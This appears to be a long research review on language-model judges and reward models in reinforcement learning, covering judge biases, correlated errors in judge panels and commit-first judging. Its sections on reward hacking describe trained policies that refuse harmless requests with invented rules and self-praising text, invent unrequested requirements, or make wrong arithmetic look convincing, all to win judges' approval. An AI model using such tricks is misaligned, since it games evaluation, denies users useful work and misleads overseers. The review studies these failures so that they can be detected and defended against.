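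These causes can all operate at once, and none of the studies separates them for a judge and a reward model together. Separating them would require training judges and reward models from different starting models on different data, then counting the errors that each combination shares. Lukassen and colleagues found that the same prompts tend to mislead typed decision models and language model judges, which hints that a large part of the errors is shared. Like reward models, most typed decision models are language models retrained to return numbers. One of them, Perplexity Decider, starts from Qwen3.8-27B, which was also one of the judges.

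### Where the judge's biases differ

The judge is most useful where the reward model has a bias that the judge lacks. The clearest example in JudgeBiasBench is a bias toward specific details. Adding numbers and technical terms to the worse response flipped 1.7 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts and 1.4 per cent of Kimi-K2's, compared with 7.8 to 38.2 per cent for the seven reward models. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the wider knowledge of general-purpose models, which helps them notice wrong details. This fits the audit by Wang and colleagues, where invented details raised Skywork-V2-8B's reward but Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually rejected them.

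Statements of identity also affected the judges and reward models differently. When the better response began by stating the author's gender, 15 to 35 per cent of the reward models' correct verdicts flipped, compared with 9 to 19 per cent for the four strong judges. The judges still did poorly, and o4-mini flipped on 25.5 per cent of the pairs that mentioned race, more than either Skywork-V2 model.

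Judges also differ, so the best choice depends on the suspected flaw. Of the four, o4-mini was the most easily misled by length but one of the least by formatting, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the reverse. Claude would be the better choice for checking padded responses from the two Skywork-V2 models, and o4-mini or Kimi-K2 for checking elaborate formatting. Overall accuracy would not reflect these differences, since Claude and o4-mini were almost equally accurate on the unedited pairs (83.9 and 83.8 per cent).

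Newer judges should differ more from reward models in some respects. Lukassen and colleagues found that the 2026 judges were less biased than typed decision models and hardly reacted to the order of the responses. Most cues mainly changed a typed decision model's verdict when it was already unsure. A simple safeguard for those models would be to treat a low-confidence approval of a suspected exploit as undecided and send it to a person. This would miss false approvals where the bias itself made the judge confident, and the same study found that well-calibrated probabilities did not protect a model from bias.

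## When training produces poor outputs that the judge approves

Most of the tests described so far used fixed sets of responses. Judging is harder during training because the policy keeps changing its outputs in ways that raise the score. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, March 2026) describes policies whose outputs were plainly poor but scored well with the judge used in training, the larger judge meant to represent true quality, and a third judge on a public benchmark.

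### Small judges trained to imitate a large one

Liu and colleagues, a team from Meta and Yale, followed the design of Gao and colleagues' study of overoptimization. In place of human raters, they used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. They call it the gold-standard judge, and its scores are the gold reward. It rated responses from 0 to 9, and Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned from about 164,000 of these ratings.

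The small models are the training judges, and they do the job of a reward model. Some are non-reasoning judges, which give a score straight away. The others are reasoning judges, which write out their thinking first. They learned to do this by imitating the reasoning that gpt-oss-120b had written for each rating, a method called distillation. A round of reinforcement learning followed, with the reward

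$$r(s,\hat{s}) = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{81}$$

where $s$ is the gold-standard judge's score and $\hat{s}$ is the training judge's. An invalid score earned −1. This second stage mainly cured formatting faults, which had spoiled 5 to 10 per cent of the judges' outputs.

Three small chat models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) then trained against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. The training method, GRPO, samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward was the training judge's expected score, so a judge that put 70 per cent probability on an 8 and 30 per cent on a 9 gave a reward of 8.3. Throughout training, gpt-oss-120b also scored the chat models' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

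### One exploit exposed, another approved

With non-reasoning training judges, most policies eventually received the top score of 9 from the judge they trained against. Their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose for a while and then fell. A larger training judge delayed the fall and usually led to a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the fall. Liu and colleagues also tried a KL penalty at four strengths, and none prevented it. Using a second judge works well here because plotting the two scores side by side would reveal the exploit.

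With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the training scores again approached the maximum, but the scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising too. From the scores alone, these judges seemed to have solved the problem. The gpt-oss-120b scores rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, and then much faster. With a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, which was too weak, the gold reward still fell.

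Liu and colleagues then read about 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, and all of them followed the same strategy. The policy refused a harmless request, justified the refusal with a rule it had made up, and added text that praised the refusal and looked as if it came from outside the response. A user who asks for an essay and gets a refusal has received nothing useful, so these are false acceptances by any ordinary standard.

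In its published reasoning on one of these outputs, the judge, gpt-oss-120b, mistakes the invented rule for a real one, concludes that refusing was correct, notes that it sees no adversarial content, and gives the output a 9.

The judge made that last check because the judging prompt told it to look for outputs written to gain a high score and to treat them as very poor. The prompt also marked where the response began and ended. Liu and colleagues had added these safeguards after seeing similar tricks in a preliminary study. They later rewrote the prompt several times to target this strategy and also put rules in the system message, but gpt-oss-120b still missed it.

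The published examples come from late in training, so it is unclear how much of the earlier, slower rise was real improvement.

### GPT-4.1 makes the same mistake

Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark with 250 creative-writing prompts and 500 hard prompts, mostly on technical subjects. A judge compares each model's response with one from a baseline model, Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing and o3-mini for the hard prompts. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, as the judge. The table gives win rates in per cent, adjusted for style by the benchmark's method.

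| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained with a pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained with a scoring reasoning judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 | 48.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6 | 60.6 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4 | 8.2 |

The policy that had learned to refuse won about 90 per cent of the creative-writing comparisons, more than Gemini 2.5 did. The benchmark used a different judge, different prompts and a pairwise format that was not used in training. The exploit carried over less well for the policies that started from the two Qwen models, which scored lower on the benchmark.

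It is hard to believe that an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 writes better than Gemini 2.5, so the result would have prompted a closer look even without the earlier reading. A gain of five or ten points might not have prompted one.

The second row of the table matters more for confirming exploits, because that policy learned to win pairwise comparisons. A judge trained from Qwen3-8B compared each response with the others to the same prompt, and the reward was the share of them that it beat. This took about six times as long as training with scores, so Liu and colleagues ran it only on a small scale. The resulting policy used a different trick. It added requirements that the user had never set, made them look like part of the request, and met them in its own response. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as genuine and mark the other response down for ignoring them.

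Without the adjustment for style, this policy won 99.2 per cent of the creative-writing comparisons and 97.2 per cent of the hard ones. The both-order rule would probably not have helped, because the exploit works in either order.

### Does kinship between the judges explain it?

An output that fools a copy may well fool the original, and the reasoning judges are in a sense small copies of gpt-oss-120b. Liu and colleagues ran several variations that bear on this. They measured how well each training judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 738 test examples, using Krippendorff's alpha:

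$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the two judges' scores and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance, so an alpha of 1 means perfect agreement. The table gives alpha times 100.

| Training judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | What gpt-oss-120b's scores did during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.82 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | Rose, then fell |
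| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.34 | Kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.94 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, not distilled | 85.99 | Fell as with non-reasoning judges |
| 4B, reasoning, not distilled | 85.10 | Fell as with non-reasoning judges |
| 8B, distilled from medium-effort reasoning | 85.99 | Ended lower than with high effort, on average |
| 8B, distilled from low-effort reasoning | 79.88 | Showed more severe reward hacking than with medium effort |

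The judges in the fifth and sixth rows learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without access to gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. Policies trained against them found exploits that fooled only the training judge. Policies trained against an unmodified Qwen3-4B reasoning judge also improved very little under gpt-oss-120b. Every fine-tuned judge in the table learned from the same scores, so that alone was not enough. Giving the non-reasoning judge rubrics that gpt-oss-120b wrote for each prompt provided some information about gpt-oss-120b's standards and raised agreement to the highest figure in the table, but the policies still fooled only the training judge.

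This is good evidence that distillation helped the exploit carry over to gpt-oss-120b. The results for reasoning effort are consistent with this but harder to interpret. The high-effort judge wrote an average of 982 tokens of reasoning, compared with 43 for the low-effort judge, so the high-effort judge had more to imitate but also more room to catch simple tricks.

The other possible explanation is that a better training judge blocks the crude exploits, leaving the policy with those that also fool strong judges. A comparison of two training judges suggests that this is not the full explanation. The distilled 4B judge and the undistilled 8B judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b about equally, but only training with the distilled judge led to exploits that gpt-oss-120b approved.

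Kinship is a weaker explanation for GPT-4.1's verdicts, because GPT-4.1 played no part in training any of these judges. But GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI and may share some habits of judgement. Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 over Gemini 2.5, the benchmark's other default judge, because GPT-4.1's versions are easier to pin down. They therefore had no verdicts from another developer's model, or from any model released in 2026. Asking a current Claude or Gemini model to judge the same outputs would be a cheap way to find out how widely the exploit works.

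For now, a developer who has distilled a training judge from a large model should avoid using the large model to check for exploits.

### Why agreement on a test set did not predict the failure

The agreement figures in the table are a poor guide to the results of training. The judge with the highest agreement led to ordinary reward hacking, and two judges only 0.05 points apart led to opposite results. The 738 test examples came from the same collection as the judges' training data, in which various language models had answered ordinary requests. Few of those answers, if any, would have relied on an invented rule. During training, a policy produced at least 1.2 million responses (1,024 per step for 1,200 steps), and GRPO reinforced whatever the judge overrated, the same kind of selection as in the earlier example of correlated biases.

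Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, worked out which of a judge's weaknesses a policy exploits first. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics questions, with small judges that compared its answers with the correct ones. For each of 14 known types of worthless answer, they measured $\hat{p}$, how often the policy wrote it before training, and FPR, how often the judge accepted it. With 256 responses per training step, the expected number of rewarded exploits per step is

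$$\text{exposure} = 256 \cdot \hat{p} \cdot \text{FPR}$$

Suppose the judge accepts one type of answer 90 per cent of the time, but the policy writes it in only 0.5 per cent of its responses. This type has an exposure of 1.2. Another type, which the judge accepts 40 per cent of the time and the policy writes in 4 per cent of its responses, has an exposure of 4.1 and should dominate the policy's responses first. In the main experiment, policies exploited a weakness in 12 runs. The first weakness exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false positive rate in only 6.

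The judges' overall accuracy did not predict which one policies would exploit more often. One judge was right 97.9 per cent of the time on ordinary answers, yet policies exploited it in all three runs on hard questions. The model it had been trained from was right 93.3 per cent of the time, and policies exploited it in one run of three. Lyu and colleagues had to add the worthless answers to the policy's earlier training data because the policy almost never wrote them unprompted. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which weakness policies come to exploit than of how often such failures arise naturally.

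When judges differ widely in accuracy, policies tend to fool the more accurate ones less thoroughly. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on school mathematics against eight judges that did not see the correct answers. Wang measured each judge's accuracy by AUC, the chance that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, which ranged from 0.68 to 0.89 before training. Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, the rank correlation between AUC and how thoroughly the policy fooled the judge was −0.69.

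Even so, the error rate before training greatly understated the rate later on. With the smaller policy, the best judge, Qwen2.5-7B, accepted 16 per cent of wrong answers at the start and 47 per cent later in training. Qwen2.5-1.5B's rate rose from 45 to 99 per cent. The judges had not changed, but the wrong answers had become more convincing. In one that Qwen2.5-7B accepted, every step was right except the final sum.

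These findings are compatible. Liu and colleagues' fine-tuned judges all had agreement between about 80 and 90, and the judges Lyu and colleagues measured were all accurate on ordinary answers. When judges are this close in accuracy, other differences between them matter more. A large gap in accuracy is still a good reason to prefer the more accurate judge, particularly for work that involves no training. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared 30 versions of judges and found that the F1 score, a standard accuracy measure, strongly predicted how well they ranked phone-operating agents (a correlation of 0.90).

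A small test set can make a judge look more accurate than it is, even on ordinary outputs. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers tuned a judge's prompt on 15 code directories until it matched human labels 80 per cent of the time. On the full set of 54 repositories, the judge matched human labels 51.9 per cent of the time.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite mismatch, in which less accurate judgements led to better policies. GPT-OSS-20B judged answers on medicine and science less accurately when it rated them from 0 to 10 than when it labelled them true or false. Yet training on the ratings produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons, probably because ratings separate responses that true-or-false verdicts leave tied. However, the final grader, GPT-OSS-120B, is closely related to the training judge.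 Given the experiment by Liu and colleagues, a gain measured that way needs an independent check.

### Checking a policy with a stronger judge

A common test for reward hacking compares the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures the gap between them on prompts unlike those in training, using a stronger judge from another model family. Both judges gave high scores to the policies that fooled gpt-oss-120b, so a test based on the gap would have found little wrong. Using a judge from a different family removes the most obvious source of shared errors, but the two judges can still make some of the same mistakes.

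Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared training judges with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The policies answered medical and scientific questions, and the judges checked each answer against a list of criteria. At each checkpoint, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent over training with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, but stayed between 15 and 21 per cent with gpt-oss-120b.

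The stronger training judge was clearly better, and in this case it had also been more accurate on ordinary answers (92 per cent agreement with the panel, against 83 for GPT-4o-mini). But even when the stronger judge was used for training, judges given the list of criteria preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the original model. The trained policy's answers covered more points but were less accurate and less concise. A judge that checks suspected exploits against the same criteria as the reward can therefore approve an answer that is worse overall.

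A gain is more credible when unrelated judges also find it. In *How2Everything* (2026), training raised a Qwen3-4B model's score for writing instructions by 13.2 points with the training judge and by 9.2 points with both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other two judges therefore found about two-thirds of the original gain, which is decent evidence of real improvement, though an exploit that worked on all three would look the same.

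Reading a sample of outputs takes little time and can supplement any of these tests. If an exploit appears in 3 per cent of outputs, someone who reads 100 at random has a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. The policy trained by Liu and colleagues used its strategy so consistently that reading a handful would have been enough. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes an automated way to detect such behaviour in the outputs produced during training, which could help a human reader find the outputs to check.

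### Answers with no content

Judges have also accepted answers with no content, as Zhao, Liu and colleagues found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). To fix this, they took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the opening sentence of each, labeled these fragments as wrong and added them to a judge's training data. The retrained judges accepted almost none of the empty answers in the tests, including kinds absent from their training data.

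Some newer models rarely accept these answers, even without special training. When Lyu and colleagues tried their 14 types on Qwen3.8-27B, released in 2026, it accepted one type on 1.5 per cent of problems, another on 0.4 per cent and the rest on none. Blocking a single known weakness during training is less effective. In two runs, they used a fixed rule to reject the type of answer that the policy had exploited first, but the policy exploited another type instead, 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other.

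## Why several judges can be wrong together, and what solving the problem first changes

A developer who distrusts one judge can ask several and act only when they agree. This works if the judges make different mistakes, but the exploit that fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 is a reason to doubt that they do. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a July preprint, tested the idea on mathematics problems with known answers. After training had made a model's answers more persuasive, three judges from different companies unanimously accepted more than half of the wrong ones. A single small judge that had to write its own answer before judging accepted about one in a hundred.

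### A pass rate that rises without accuracy

Zhou used GSM8K, a set of school math problems that each have one numerical answer. Qwen3-4B, a small open model from 2025, wrote four answers to each training question and then judged them itself. For judging, it was given the question, the answer and the working, but no reference answer. Training made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Zhou calls this loop self-play and ran it for two rounds. The gold reward came from an answer key that was not used in judging or training.

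Zhou also switched off the model's reasoning mode and made it reply in a fixed format to keep its accuracy low. A model that is nearly always right would give the judge few wrong answers to accept.

On the 1,319 test questions, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed near 0.20. Zhou argues that a judge without a reference answer rates how plausible an answer looks, so training against it makes answers more plausible whether or not they are right. To check this, Zhou kept the original judge fixed and showed it wrong answers from before and after self-play. The 4B judge accepted 65 per cent of the earlier answers and 89 per cent of the later ones, and an 8B judge's acceptance rate rose from 44 to 93 per cent. Padding doesn't explain the change, because the later answers that fooled the judge were shorter on average. They were cleanly laid out, with mistakes in the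 arithmetic.

In a control run, Zhou rewarded answers that matched the answer key instead of answers the judge approved. The gap between pass rate and accuracy then hardly changed, and accuracy rose by three points. The problem therefore came from the judge's verdicts, not the training method.

Wang found much the same: the judges accepted more and more answers wherever Wang recorded acceptance rates, but average accuracy on held-out problems never rose by more than 4 points with any policy and judge. Rewarding correct answers with the same recipe raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points that way, which could be chance, so the judge may not be the reason it failed to improve.

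### How wide the gap can get

Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $m$ the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge accepts right answers at a rate of $1-m$ and wrong ones at a rate of $f$, so

$$\text{pass rate} = a(1-m) + (1-a)f$$

Subtracting the accuracy gives the amount by which the judge overstates it:

$$\text{gap} = (1-a)f - am$$

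Before self-play, $a$ was 0.209, $f$ was 0.651 and $m$ was 0.036. The formula gives $0.791 \times 0.651 - 0.209 \times 0.036 = 0.507$, which equals the measured gap between the pass rate of 0.716 and 0.209. After self-play, $a$ was 0.202, $f$ was 0.906 and $m$ was 0.035, so the formula gives 0.716, compared with a measured gap of 0.735. The two differ slightly because the published values of $f$ and $m$ come from one of the three runs, while the measured gap is an average over all three.

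Since $f$ cannot exceed 1 and $m$ cannot fall below 0, the gap is at most $1-a$. Zhou presents this as a falsifiable bound, but no experiment could break it, because a pass rate cannot exceed 1. The useful finding is how much of the available room self-play used up:

| Policy and task | Accuracy before | Largest possible gap | Gap after self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
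| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning allowed | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

The gap reached more than 90 per cent of its maximum when reasoning was suppressed. Allowing reasoning made the maximum much smaller, and the gap reached only about half of it. On the factual questions, the judge then slightly understated the accuracy. The headline result therefore describes a policy that is usually wrong, and few developers would train such a policy this way. But a collection of suspected exploits resembles that policy's output more than ordinary chatbot output does, because a search has filled the collection with poor responses.

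### Larger judges, other families and stricter prompts

Zhou then tested the 4B policy's answers on judges that were not used in its training. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers that each judge accepted in one run on the full test set.

| Judge | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65.1 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9 | 76.6 |
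| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 56.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4 | 91.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three accepting | 43.8 | 55.2 |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers than before, so self-play had found more than a quirk of Qwen3-4B. In the run shown, the panel accepted 55 per cent of wrong answers, the lowest rate of the three runs, which averaged 65 per cent. Because approval had to be unanimous, the panel also accepted only about 64 per cent of right answers in that run, so its approval hardly separated right answers from wrong ones.

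Even when told to work the problem out itself and to reject the answer when unsure, the judge accepted 71.9 per cent of the wrong answers in a sample of 128 questions. Training a Qwen policy against the Llama judge left a gap of 0.40. Training against the panel backfired because the policy learned to satisfy all three judges at once, and the panel's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41 to 73 per cent. Acceptance by Qwen3-14B, which had no role in that training, rose from 56 to 85 per cent.

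None of these remedies solved the problem, but the choice of judge mattered. Qwen3-14B accepted fewer wrong answers than the smaller Qwen3 models. Wang also found that larger judges within a family are harder to exploit, and that judges of similar size can differ widely. Late in the smaller policy's training, Llama-3.1-8B accepted 76 per cent of wrong answers, OLMo-2-7B 89 per cent and Qwen2.5-7B 47 per cent.

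*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), a study of judges that check solutions, gives more support for mixing families. It found that judges accept too many wrong solutions from themselves and their own family, and that they are more reliable when their own solutions look different from the solver's. The Llama row in Zhou's table fits that finding, but the Gemma row doesn't, because Gemma comes from another family and accepted even more wrong answers than the policy's own judge. The 2025 study also measured ordinary solutions, not ones optimized to win a judge's approval.

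### Why unanimous approval can mean so little

Suppose that half of a policy's wrong answers are crude and half are convincing. Each of three judges accepts 20 per cent of the crude ones and 90 per cent of the convincing ones, or 55 per cent overall. If the judges' mistakes were independent across all wrong answers, all three would accept $0.55^3$, or 17 per cent, of them. If their mistakes are independent only within each type, all three accept 0.8 per cent of the crude answers and 73 per cent of the convincing ones, which averages 37 per cent. As training moves the policy from crude to convincing answers, the share of wrong answers that all three accept rises towards 73 per cent.

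Zhou proves a general version. Let $s$ be how plausible a wrong answer looks and $q_i(s)$ the probability that judge $i$ accepts it. If every $q_i$ rises with $s$, and the judges' remaining errors are independent, then for three judges

$$\Pr[\text{all three accept}] = \overline{q_1 q_2 q_3} \ge \bar q_1 \, \bar q_2 \, \bar q_3$$

A bar marks an average over all wrong answers, so the right-hand side is the rate for fully independent judges. The left-hand side is larger because the same answers raise all the probabilities. A similar weakness affects majority votes, weighted votes and any other rule under which an extra approval can only help an answer, because no way of counting votes will reject an answer that looks right to every judge.

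In the mathematics experiment, however, most of the panel's failure comes from how often each judge was fooled individually, and correlation explains the rest. Independent judges with the same individual rates would have unanimously accepted about 497 of the wrong answers (47 per cent), and the real panel accepted 581. Correlation mattered more when Zhou asked three judges about wrong computer programs that had not been optimized by training. The three unanimously accepted 16 per cent of the programs, 2.4 times the rate for independent judges but still below the 26 per cent that the best single judge accepted.

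The proof assumes that every judge responds to the same appearance of correctness, so it doesn't apply to a judge that can check the answer another way.

### Panels of stronger models

Zhou's judges have at most 14 billion parameters and date from 2024 and 2025. Stronger judges make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain seem to overlap more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this with a standard formula for the number of independent judges that a panel is worth:

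$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges are equivalent to ten independent judges when this correlation is 0, but to only one when it is 1. The results below come from 400 pairs of responses in RewardBench.

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of the majority |
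|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All six large models and five small ones | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from competing companies, all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their majority vote was only about a point more accurate than the average member. The number of independent judges a panel is equivalent to is also a poor guide to its accuracy. Adding weak models to the large ones doubled that number, from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel was still less accurate than the three models together. The mixed panel was more accurate on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons.

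Wrong labels in the benchmark could explain much of the correlation among the strong judges. Suppose 4 per cent of the labels are wrong and all three judges answer those pairs correctly, which the benchmark counts as errors. If each judge has a total error rate of 8 per cent and its real mistakes are independent of the others', the correlation is about 0.48. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10 per cent of the labels barely changed the correlation among ten small-model judges, but those judges were wrong more than a third of the time, so a few bad labels made little difference. Bad labels could account for half the errors of a judge with an 8 per cent error rate.

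Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, also found strong dependence. Nine judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided whether one sentence follows from another. On 1,000 items, they were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with a theoretical 99.99 per cent for independent judges of the same accuracy. Their answers were scored against the majority view of 100 annotators, who often disagreed, so some of the judges' errors are probably defensible readings.

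The best single judge in Kohli's study matched or beat the panel, within a fraction of a point, on every dataset. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which checked labels for online shopping, the panel instead beat each of its 21 combinations of model and prompt, even though together they were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges. So a panel of correlated judges can still be useful, depending on how much better its best judge is than the rest. Identifying the best judge also requires labelled examples, which someone confirming suspected exploits may not have.

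Judges from different companies may share fewer errors, but the evidence is mixed. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also found more overlap in errors between models from the same developer, as well as between more accurate models. But for the large models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the correlation across companies (0.42) was about the same as among the Gemini models (0.40).

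Changing the type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language model judges with typed decision models, including JEV. The language models repeated nearly all of JEV's confident errors, even at high reasoning effort. Backing a cheap judge with an expensive one would therefore correct few of the cheap judge's confident errors. Some of these errors may reflect disagreement among the human raters, according to the study.

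Judges can also share an error on something as clear-cut as a mathematical proof. *QEDBENCH* (2026) asked models to prove a false statement in abstract algebra, and some invented a false property of polynomial rings to do it. Human graders gave these proofs 0, but nearly every leading model used as a judge gave them 0.9 or 1.0. The request implied that the statement was true, and the judges accepted this.

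### Writing an answer before judging one

Zhou's successful remedy was commit-first judging. The judge must write "My answer:" and then its own result before making any comparison, and it accepts the candidate answer only if the two match. The candidate answer can stay visible throughout. On the same sample of 128 questions, false acceptance fell from 71.9 per cent with the prompt that only asked the judge to recompute the answer to 1.2 per cent with commit-first judging, or roughly one of the sample's about 90 wrong answers.

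Results on larger samples support the same conclusion. Zhou had Qwen3-4B solve all 1,319 test problems without seeing the candidate answers, then compared its answers with the candidates. It accepted 1.0 per cent of the wrong answers after self-play and 97 per cent of the right ones. When Zhou used the method as the reward during training, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. Accuracy again stayed flat, so the method stopped the false acceptances without making the policy better at mathematics.

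The reason for the low rate is simple. If the judge reaches its answer independently of the candidate, it can accept a wrong candidate only by making the same mistake itself. Let $c$ be the judge's accuracy on the problems where the candidate is wrong. Then

$$\Pr[\text{accept} \mid \text{candidate wrong}] \le 1 - c$$

Qwen3-4B solved 93 per cent of the problems, which limits the share of wrong answers it should accept to about 7 per cent. The actual rate was lower because two wrong answers to such a problem rarely match. The judge given the recomputation prompt accepted 71.9 per cent of wrong answers, about ten times the limit, so it cannot have worked out its answers independently, whatever its instructions were.

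Zhou concludes that seeing the candidate answer before committing to its own biased the judge towards the candidate. Part of the improvement may instead come from having more room to reason. The ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, and its instructions list the score before the explanation. In a repeat with a Gemma policy, the judge that solved the problems first had its reasoning mode on and a limit of 2,048 tokens. A natural control would be an ordinary judge with the same limit that could also reason before scoring.

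### What the judge has to know

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, work out how much a judge's solving ability matters when it has no reference answer. They assume that the judge privately solves the problem and approves whatever matches. If there are $k$ possible answers and a mistaken judge is equally likely to land on any wrong one, it accepts a given wrong answer with probability

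$$\frac{1-c}{k-1}$$

A judge that solves 60 per cent of four-option questions would falsely accept 13 per cent of wrong answers if its errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options. With free-form answers, the rate would be close to zero. But if the judge and the policy always make the same mistake, the rate rises to 40 per cent. Commit-first judging is therefore least effective against errors that the judge and the policy share.

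In this model, a judge that solves questions no better than guessing cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. Chen and colleagues tested this with Claude Sonnet. It solved 27 per cent of five-option research mathematics questions, where guessing gives 20 per cent. When it graded one right and one wrong answer to one of these questions, it gave the right answer the higher score 49 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. On factual questions, it solved 57 per cent and gave the right answer the higher score 74 per cent of the time.

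The solving rate that matters can be well below the reported one. Claude Sonnet appeared to solve 84 per cent of GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate science questions, but the rate fell to 63 per cent when Chen and colleagues included the questions where it reached its output limit before answering.

A judge that can solve a problem may still misjudge answers to it. Qwen3-4B could solve 93 per cent of Zhou's problems, but after self-play it accepted 91 per cent of the wrong answers when it only had to score them. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports the opposite error, rejecting right answers. When strict thresholds limited judges to accepting about a third of all answers, between two thirds and four fifths of the right answers they rejected were to questions they could answer correctly themselves. An ordinary judge evidently doesn't always use its ability to solve a problem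 when it scores answers. Commit-first judging makes it do so, which is probably why the method helps so much on problems the judge can solve.

The method produces false alarms on problems that the judge can't solve. A judge that solves 60 per cent of a set will reject about 40 per cent of the right answers, and each rejection then looks like a confirmed exploit. A physics study, *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), shows that judges can follow a wrong answer even when the work they are marking is correct. The researchers gave five models a deliberately corrupted reference solution. On five of the longer questions, all five models gave zero to correct work that a human marker had given full marks.

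### Programs, where answers do not match exactly

Two correct programs can look very different, so commit-first judging needs a looser comparison. Zhou tested this on 120 recent programming problems. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each, this time with its reasoning left on, and hidden tests determined which ones worked. Zhou did no training, but picked the program that the judge rated highest out of $k$ and measured how far the judge's pass rate for the picked programs exceeded the share that passed the hidden tests.

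When the 1.7B model judged its own programs, that gap grew from 0.20 for a single program to 0.59 for the best of 16, while the share of picked programs that worked rose only from 27 to 29 per cent. Choosing among more candidates had mainly selected programs that the judge overrated. Best-of-$n$ sampling against a flawed reward model has the same effect.

Commit-first judging, in which the judge sketched an algorithm before grading, had mixed results on the same programs. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the gap for the best of 16 fell from 0.38 to 0.23. With the 1.7B judge it rose from 0.59 to 0.64, because that model's own solutions were mostly wrong. Qwen3-14B also ended at 0.23. When Zhou required a complete runnable program instead of a sketch, the gaps barely changed, at 0.66 for the 1.7B judge, 0.23 for the 8B and 0.20 for the 14B, so a vague commitment isn't the main reason for the remaining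 errors.

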